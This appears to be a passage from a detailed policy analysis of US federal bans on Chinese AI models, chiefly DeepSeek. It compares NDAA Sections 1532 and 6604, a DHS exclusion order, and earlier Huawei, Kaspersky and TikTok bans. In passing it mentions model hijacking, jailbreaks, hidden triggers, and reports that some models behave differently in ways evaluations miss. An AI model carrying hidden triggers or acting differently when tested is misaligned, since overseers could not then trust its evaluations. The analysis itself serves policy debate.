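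AI models make it even harder to decide how broad a ban should be, because anyone can alter and rename them. An American company may download Alibaba's Qwen, train it further on its own data and sell the result under a new name. A narrow definition would allow that product, along with any faults in the original weights, while a broad one would ban an American product whose buyer, and perhaps seller, does not know its origin. According to Just Security, the coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have built in models from Zhipu, so a contractor's programmers might use a Chinese model without choosing one. The rules adopted since 2025 had to settle on a definition somewhere between the narrow and the broad.

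A company that hosts a model in America may also need a contract with the model's developer. Moonshot's license for Kimi K3 requires any company that sells access to the model and has annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. An American cloud provider's customers might never see the terms of that agreement.

### Managing the risk without a ban

Gertz, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and Sherman, who runs a research firm, argue that Washington keeps reducing a wide range of risks to one question: ban the product or do nothing. They would reserve bans for cases where the risk is high, other safeguards are unlikely to work and the ban itself would do little harm. For everything else they want a menu of measures:

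- technical limits, such as stronger encryption, or methods that analyze data on a user's device without sending it to a central server;
- changes to corporate governance that reduce the Chinese government's influence over a company;
- independent audits, staff training on insider threats, and checks on who a company's customers are;
- partial bans that cover one component, region or part of the market.

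They say a safeguard should work even if the company is dishonest, and should not need constant supervision by overstretched officials. They admit that many existing safeguards fail this standard. Reviewing TikTok's source code, for example, would probably not reveal malicious code hidden among millions of lines that change with every update.

In *Managing the Risks of China's Access to U.S. Data*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, Harrell (2025) calls for a systematic framework to replace rules scattered across many agencies and laws. He distinguishes espionage, influence campaigns, cyberattacks and physical attacks through connected devices, because a safeguard against one may not work against another. He writes that encryption and third-party storage could reduce many of the risks to data, but that they help much less against malware when a Chinese company still controls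 the software and its updates.

Harrell's distinction strengthens the critics' case on open weights but weakens it on the app, because DeepSeek controls its own service and encrypting the connection does not hide prompts from the company. Gertz and Sherman's conditions lead to much the same result. They were writing mostly about the American market as a whole, where bans impose heavy costs on consumers and businesses. A ban on federal use costs far less, because agencies can buy capable American models. Banning the hosted app from government devices therefore meets their conditions fairly easily, but banning local copies for all purposes does not clearly meet them.

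The most developed alternative for AI is an August 2026 Just Security article, which proposes that the government test Chinese models, publish the results, and then write standards for hijacking, jailbreaks, hidden triggers and ideological slant. Any model that met the standards would count as safe, whatever its country of origin. The standards would begin as voluntary guidance and enter federal contracts later, as NIST's rules for protecting sensitive data did for defense contractors. The article estimates that regular testing would cost $60 million a year and judges that no Chinese model would currently come close to passing. This approach might therefore exclude the same products as a ban at first, but a developer could regain access by fixing its model. A second Just Security article, *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), proposes testing all models for dangers such as cyberattacks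 and bioweapons, and access to the American market could depend on the results.

Supporters of bans answer that the government would act too late. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP (November 2026) compares Chinese AI to Huawei. Small rural carriers kept buying Huawei equipment after the 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove and replace it. The committees expect AI models to be harder to trace than equipment because each copy can be adapted and built into other products. They also found that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss, which is an argument against relying on testing.

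The record of federal testing partly supports them. CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department held the results for months because its leaders could not decide what to do, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, whose author led AI diplomacy at the State Department at the time. On the other hand, the cost of replacing Huawei equipment came from private carriers' networks, which federal procurement rules did not control. Agencies can restrict their own use of a model now without settling what private companies may do.

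Some of the committees' evidence has little to do with procurement. The committees describe attacks on South Korean banks in the fall of 2026 in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Barring American agencies from using DeepSeek would not stop criminals from using the model's weights.

### Punishment without trial, and the cost to research

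Kaspersky and Huawei both argued that Congress had punished them by name without a trial, which the Constitution forbids as a bill of attainder. Mulligan and Linebaugh explain that courts decide whether a law is punishment by comparing its burden with historical punishments, asking whether it serves a purpose other than punishment, and examining what motivated Congress.

Kaspersky lost its challenge in the federal appeals court in Washington in 2018. The court found that Congress genuinely aimed to protect government computers and that the company had lost only one customer, though an important one. It held that Congress did not have to choose the mildest effective measure, and that a few hostile remarks by legislators did not prove that Congress intended to punish the company. A federal district court in Texas drew on that decision when it dismissed Huawei's suit in February 2020. It reasoned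 that Section 889 withheld federal money from Huawei's products but left the company free to sell to everyone else.

A law keeping DeepSeek off government systems would probably survive the same challenge. DeepSeek could cite its sponsors' accusations of theft as evidence that they want to punish the company, but it would still have to overcome the law's obvious protective purpose. These rulings are of little help in judging a ban on private use, under which DeepSeek would lose far more than one customer. Nor do they settle whether naming a company is good policy. The 2018 supply chain act at least gives a supplier notice and a chance to respond.

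The objection about research reached court in Texas in 2023, when the Coalition for Independent Technology Research challenged the state's TikTok ban on behalf of professors at public universities. The professors could no longer study or teach about the app on university devices and networks, which the coalition argued violated the First Amendment. Judge Robert Pitman dismissed the case that December. He treated state devices and networks as government property that is not open for general public expression. Restrictions on such property need only be reasonable and neutral between viewpoints. He considered protecting state data a reasonable aim, and professors could still use TikTok on their own devices and connections.

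That last point works less well for AI. A professor can study TikTok on a personal phone, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs a cluster of specialized processors, which a professor is likely to have only through a university. The exception for security research in the federal device bills addresses part of this objection. Without such an exception, a ban on the models could stop the government from running the kind of test that supporters cite, since CAISI had to run DeepSeek's models to find their faults.

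### What Section 889 cost and what auditors could verify

Section 889 worried the officials who had to carry it out. Gallagher recounts that in June 2019 Russell Vought, then acting budget director, asked for two more years to apply Part B and the restriction on grants. He warned that many suppliers, including small businesses, might stop selling to the government. But within days he told Congress that agencies would meet the deadline. In 2020 Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, feared that one camera in a parking lot, six or seven levels down the supply chain, could disqualify a major contractor.

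These were predictions, and the government had little data to test them. When procurement regulators issued the Part B rule in July 2020, they acknowledged that information about how much covered equipment existed and what it would cost to replace was "extremely limited." The $5 billion program for carriers is a poor substitute for that data because it paid for a different policy.

In May 2026, GAO, the congressional watchdog, published better evidence about compliance in a two-year review of six departments with intelligence offices: Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and Treasury. GAO interviewed officials, examined policies and asked each department to run a new search of its network or equipment records between September and December 2025.

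Four departments reported no covered equipment connected to their networks. Defense found three devices, blocked them from outside access and began removing them. Energy found one possible device and was checking whether the scan result was wrong. Treasury still had unconnected analog cameras at one facility and was replacing them. Justice bought phones under waivers and forbids agents to connect them to its networks. GAO made no recommendations.

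These low numbers suggest that agencies have mostly cleared the equipment from the networks they can see. The Defense Department's history is less reassuring. In 2019 it counted more than 300 networked surveillance devices from the five named companies, over 40 percent of them in secure spaces, and more than 1,000 others that were not on its main network. Officials discussed what to do in 2021 but could not agree, and they took no further action at the time. In August 2025 they did not know whether the devices off the main network were still in use, though one official thought most had probably worn out and been replaced.

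The searches also had gaps. All six departments used network scans and equipment inventories, but only three checked purchasing records and only Defense physically inspected equipment. Scans can miss classified networks and devices that connect only occasionally. GAO did not ask departments to look for the five companies' subsidiaries and affiliates, because no authoritative public list of them exists. Resellers can also hide a product's origin. Treasury did not know that the ban covered some of its cameras until investigators found that an American company had sold them under its own brand.

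Compliance with an AI ban would be harder to check. A scanner can often identify a router's manufacturer, but a renamed model inside a commercial product may show no trace of its developer. Homeland Security found and removed some software from the named companies during GAO's review, so agencies can find banned software when the product is recognizable. GAO did not audit contractors' compliance with Part B. Such an audit would be the closest precedent for finding Chinese models in a contractor's own systems.

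GAO also did not try to measure whether Chinese espionage fell after Section 889, and a count of removed devices could not show that. Harrell noted that a public list of major cyber incidents since 2006 did not appear to include one in which Beijing had clearly relied on a major Chinese technology company, although the details of some attacks remain secret. With no confirmed cases before the ban, the absence of cases afterward is weak evidence that it worked. The Chinese-linked hacking group Volt Typhoon has been breaking into American telecommunications and other critical infrastructure since at least 2021, after both parts of Section 889 had taken effect. Supporters can argue that the ban closed a route before China used it, while critics can argue that China had other routes and did not need that one.

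## Where the two sides part, and how the rules of 2025 and 2026 answer

While the DeepSeek bills sat in committee, Congress and the Department of Homeland Security restricted the company by other means. Two provisions of the FY2026 NDAA, which Congress passed in December 2025, apply to the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. An order that DHS issued in July 2026 applies to civilian agencies. None of these measures restricts private use.

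### Section 1532: the Defense Department

AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, a page in a public archive of AI laws, reproduces the stricter of the two provisions. That provision gave the Secretary of Defense until January 2026, 30 days after enactment, to require the exclusion and removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and devices.

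Covered AI means any AI developed by "the Chinese company DeepSeek" or by High-Flyer, along with any successor systems from the same developers. It also includes AI from any company that High-Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it directly or indirectly holds at least 20 percent. Because funding of any size is enough, High-Flyer could not avoid the definition by investing in a new company and keeping its stake at 19.9 percent. Congress also named DeepSeek separately from its owner, so selling DeepSeek would probably not end this ban the way selling TikTok's American business ended the TikTok ban. New owners could still argue that DeepSeek was no longer a "Chinese company."

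The same 30-day deadline applied to contractors, who may not use covered AI "with respect to the performance of a contract" with the Defense Department. Like the TikTok contract clause, and unlike Part B of Section 889, the ban does not cover a contractor's other business. Section 1532 is stricter than Section 889 in one respect, since it has no exemption for minor components. But like Cassidy and Rosen's contractor bill, it has no penalty, no duty to certify compliance and no instruction to write a contract clause.

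The Secretary may waive the ban case by case for scientific research, for testing and analysis needed for national security, for counterterrorism and other military operations, or for mission-critical functions. The Secretary must then take whatever steps he considers necessary to reduce the risk. The text sets no time limit on a waiver, while the TikTok guidance capped each exception at one year.

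Congress also told the Secretary to consider, within the same 30 days, guidance to remove other companies' AI. The guidance can cover any company that is based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, appears on certain US trade or military blacklists, or is under the unmitigated influence of one of those countries, but only if the Secretary also finds that its AI poses a national security risk. He may decide not to issue the guidance, but if he does issue it, the contractor ban automatically extends to that AI.

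### Section 6604: the intelligence agencies

The second provision, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, is much narrower. It gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write standards for removing "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from the intelligence agencies' national security systems, which are, broadly, the computers that handle intelligence, military command and classified information. The standards also cover systems that contractors run for the agencies, and they must include exceptions for national security and research. The section does not mention purchases.

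The wording suits the target poorly. Many classified systems have no connection to the public internet, so DeepSeek's app could not reach its servers from them. A downloaded model could run there, but the word "application" may not cover it. This weakness matters more for the CIA and the intelligence offices of civilian departments than for the National Security Agency and other intelligence agencies inside the Defense Department, which Section 1532 also covers.

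### Order 2026-01: the civilian agencies

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 under the 2018 supply chain act, on the Federal Acquisition Security Council's recommendation. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), which quotes the order at length, civilian agencies had to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates immediately. The exclusion applies to approved product lists and online marketplaces too. Agencies also had to remove DeepSeek products from their systems immediately or request an exception. Besides DeepSeek's own products, the order covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations."

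It does not apply to civilian agencies' national security systems or to systems that hold compartmented intelligence, the most closely guarded kind. This leaves a gap, since a classified State Department network outside the department's intelligence bureau seems to fall under none of the three measures. The Secretary of Defense could close most of that gap by issuing his own order under the 2018 act.

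DHS's reasons mostly concern the hosted service. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives cyber and intelligence agencies extensive access to private companies' infrastructure. DeepSeek collects personal information when a user creates an account, and it may track the user's device. Prompts from federal employees or vendors could carry sensitive data to China and give its government "actionable intelligence." DHS also cited research that found critical vulnerabilities in the iPhone app, and warned that the models themselves might contain malware or other flaws.

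DHS did not claim that anyone had breached federal data or that Chinese authorities had obtained any, as EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) points out. The order, like the Kaspersky directive, rested on potential harm. The public documents give no estimate of the cost to agencies or suppliers.

The order's original release date is July 24, 2026. DHS filed it for public inspection on October 19 and published it in the Federal Register the next day, according to The Dispute Index's *DHS DeepSeek federal ban and China's response* (2026). The public therefore learned of the ban almost three months after it took effect.

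Agencies could request an exception "within 60 days of the issuance of this order." That period ended on September 22 if counted from July 24, about four weeks before DHS disclosed the order. Bot Mutiny notes that the notice does not explain how the 60 days relate to the July date, but the wording ties them to issuance, not publication. Agencies presumably received the order in July and could meet the deadline. A company selling a DeepSeek-based tool may not have known it needed to ask its customer to seek an exception.

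A request needs a "compelling justification," such as harm to mission-critical work, and must describe other ways to limit the risk. CISA approves or rejects each request in writing. Until removal is complete, DHS only encourages agencies to monitor their traffic, log activity and watch for data leaving their networks.

The first known order under the 2018 act followed a similar timetable. The Director of National Intelligence barred Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company, from intelligence agency contracts and ordered its products off the agencies' systems. The order took effect on July 11, 2025, but the director's office did not post it on SAM.gov, the federal contracting database, until September 18, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). Mondaq's *Off the Supply Chain* shows that the public entry attributes the decision to information the government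 gave Acronis in a notice. DHS explained its decision on DeepSeek much more fully, so outsiders can at least compare its reasons with the scope of the ban.

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected on October 20 that Washington was "overstretching the concept of national security" and politicizing trade and technology. She promised to protect Chinese companies' lawful rights. She questioned American motives but did not address the data DeepSeek stores in China. South Korea shares the worry about DeepSeek. Its foreign, trade and defense ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

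### The app or the weights

Supporters and critics of a ban disagree more about downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models than about its app. Section 6604 follows the TikTok law in naming an application. Section 1532 and the DHS order are closer to the Kaspersky ban, which covers anything Kaspersky developed, wherever it runs. Both the section and the order therefore require an agency to remove DeepSeek's weights even from an isolated server, unless the agency has a waiver or exception.

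The DHS order's reasoning for this result is thin. The Dispute Index observes that the order's scope is wider than its discussion of hosted services. Storage in China, account tracking and flaws in the iPhone app do not matter to an agency running its own copy. Only the warning about malware and vulnerabilities in the models applies there, and DHS presented it as a possibility. CAISI's hijacking tests would have supported the order better, though critics could have replied that a developer can fix that weakness.

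### The original model or anything built on it

DHS chose a broad rule that also covers other companies' products. The closest precedent is again the Kaspersky ban, which, unlike Section 889, makes no exception for minor components.

The word "implementations" is hard to interpret. The most natural reading is that the order bans products that run on a DeepSeek model. KSL's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, a Reuters report, follows this reading and refers to "third-party services using the Chinese AI model." But "developed using" could also describe ordinary software partly coded with DeepSeek's help, or an American model trained on DeepSeek's answers. The order's quoted language does not settle whether the ban extends to these cases, which an agency would struggle to detect.

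Section 1532 does not mention products built on DeepSeek's models, and the word "successor" covers only later systems from the same developers. But a company that fine-tunes a DeepSeek model (trains it further on its own data) usually adjusts the existing parameters only slightly, so the Defense Department could reasonably say that the result is still AI developed by DeepSeek.

Models based on DeepSeek's work in other ways are harder to classify. DeepSeek made its smaller versions of R1 by training Meta's Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's answers. The smaller versions probably count as DeepSeek's AI, although other companies built the underlying models. If an American company trained its own model on R1's answers, the model would contain none of DeepSeek's parameters, and Section 1532 would probably not apply. Congress gave no test for how much of a model must come from DeepSeek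 for the section to apply.

### One company or a whole country

All three measures name DeepSeek, as the earlier bans named Kaspersky, Huawei and TikTok. Critics had warned that naming specific companies would miss DeepSeek's competitors, and for civilian agencies it does. The DHS order does not stop an agency from using Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The Federal Acquisition Security Council can recommend orders against those companies, but it would have to review each one.

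For the Defense Department, Congress combined the two approaches. Section 1532 bans one company's AI outright and lets the Secretary extend the ban to AI companies tied to four countries. This power is modeled on the Secretary's power to add companies under Section 889, but it is broader because it can cover a company based in one of the four countries even if that country's government has no stake in it. Extending the ban requires a finding of risk, so Chinese models are not all banned automatically, which leaves some room for the product-by-product judgment that critics want.

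Neither Section 1532 nor Section 6604 offers DeepSeek a way to regain access by improving its models. The 2018 act allows for this in principle, because the council considers a supplier's efforts to reduce the risk before recommending an order. No adopted rule comes closer to the proposal that a model should be allowed if it passes federal tests.

### Congress or the executive branch

DHS acted first against Kaspersky, and Congress followed within three months. With DeepSeek, Congress acted first, 11 months after the release of R1, and DHS took another seven months to cover civilian agencies. The 2018 procedure was slower than legislation in this case. Individual agencies had blocked the app within days, so the delay probably mattered more for third-party products than for the app itself.

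The executive process gives the supplier a chance to answer, and it also let DHS write a rule about third-party products that neither NDAA provision contains. One disadvantage is that the DeepSeek order, unlike a statute, was not public from the day it was issued, so contractors who had not heard of it could hardly comply.

A future administration could revoke the DHS order without Congress. Section 1532 would be harder to undo, although the Secretary could weaken it with waivers. The end of the TikTok device ban shows that a statute's effect also depends on how the executive branch interprets it.

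### One contractor under four rules

Suppose a Virginia software company downloads R1's weights, fine-tunes the model on repair manuals and runs it on an American cloud. It sells a federal agency access to the tool, and the agency's mechanics use it to look up repairs without any of their prompts reaching DeepSeek.

Under the TikTok-style device bill, the agency could probably keep the tool, because the Virginia company has no tie to High-Flyer and its tool is not DeepSeek's app. The agency's lawyers might still hesitate, since the bill does not say whether "the DeepSeek application" includes the model behind it.

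Under the No Adversarial AI Act, the agency would have to consider removing the tool if it were listed, but could keep it. For the tool to be listed, the council would first have to list DeepSeek, despite the doubt about whether a private company counts as a "foreign adversary." It would then have to decide whether the listing covers a fine-tuned version that an American company sells under its own name, and the bill has no rule for how much additional training turns a Chinese model into an American one.

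The answer is clearest under Section 1532. If the customer is the Defense Department, the company is almost certainly using covered AI to perform its contract and must stop unless the Secretary grants a waiver. Running the model on an American cloud makes no difference. It is less clear whether the ban covers a subcontractor that runs the model for the Virginia company, because the ban applies to a contractor "under a contract with the Department," and a subcontractor's agreement is with another company.

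The DHS order requires a civilian agency customer to remove the tool or obtain an exception, because the tool runs on a DeepSeek model. The company's own duty comes from a standard contract clause. According to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*, a contractor may not provide prohibited products or use them to perform the contract. But an order issued after the solicitation binds the company only once the agency adds it to the contract, so the agency could have to remove the tool before the company has to stop supplying it.

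The results depend on the facts. In the table below, the customer is the Defense Department under Section 1532 and a civilian agency under the other three measures.

| Change to the example | Device bill | No Adversarial AI Act | Section 1532 | Order 2026-01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency staff use DeepSeek's own app | Barred | Agency decides, if the council lists DeepSeek | Barred | Barred |
| The company uses its model for the contract, but the agency has no access to it | Probably allowed | Not addressed | Barred | Depends on what "use" means in the contract clause |
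| The company uses its model only for private clients | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The tool runs on an American model trained on DeepSeek's answers | Allowed | Unclear | Probably allowed | Unclear |
| The tool runs on a fine-tuned Kimi K3 | Allowed | Agency decides, if the council lists it | Allowed, unless the Secretary has issued guidance against it | Allowed |

Doubt about what counts as "use" predates DeepSeek. After the Acronis order, The National Law Review warned that contractors could only guess what the clause prohibits until procurement regulators explained it. The question is more pressing for AI, because a contractor's employee can consult a model while drafting a report and leave no trace in the finished work.

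### Two limits

These bans do not cut DeepSeek off from American technology. By June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding the company to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

The government can also use supply chain powers against companies that are not from rival states. In 2026 the executive branch labeled the American AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute with the Defense Department over usage restrictions on its model Claude, according to Polsinelli's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*. The federal appeals court in Washington backed the department on a broad reading of the 2018 act, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could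 Chill Contractor Speech*.
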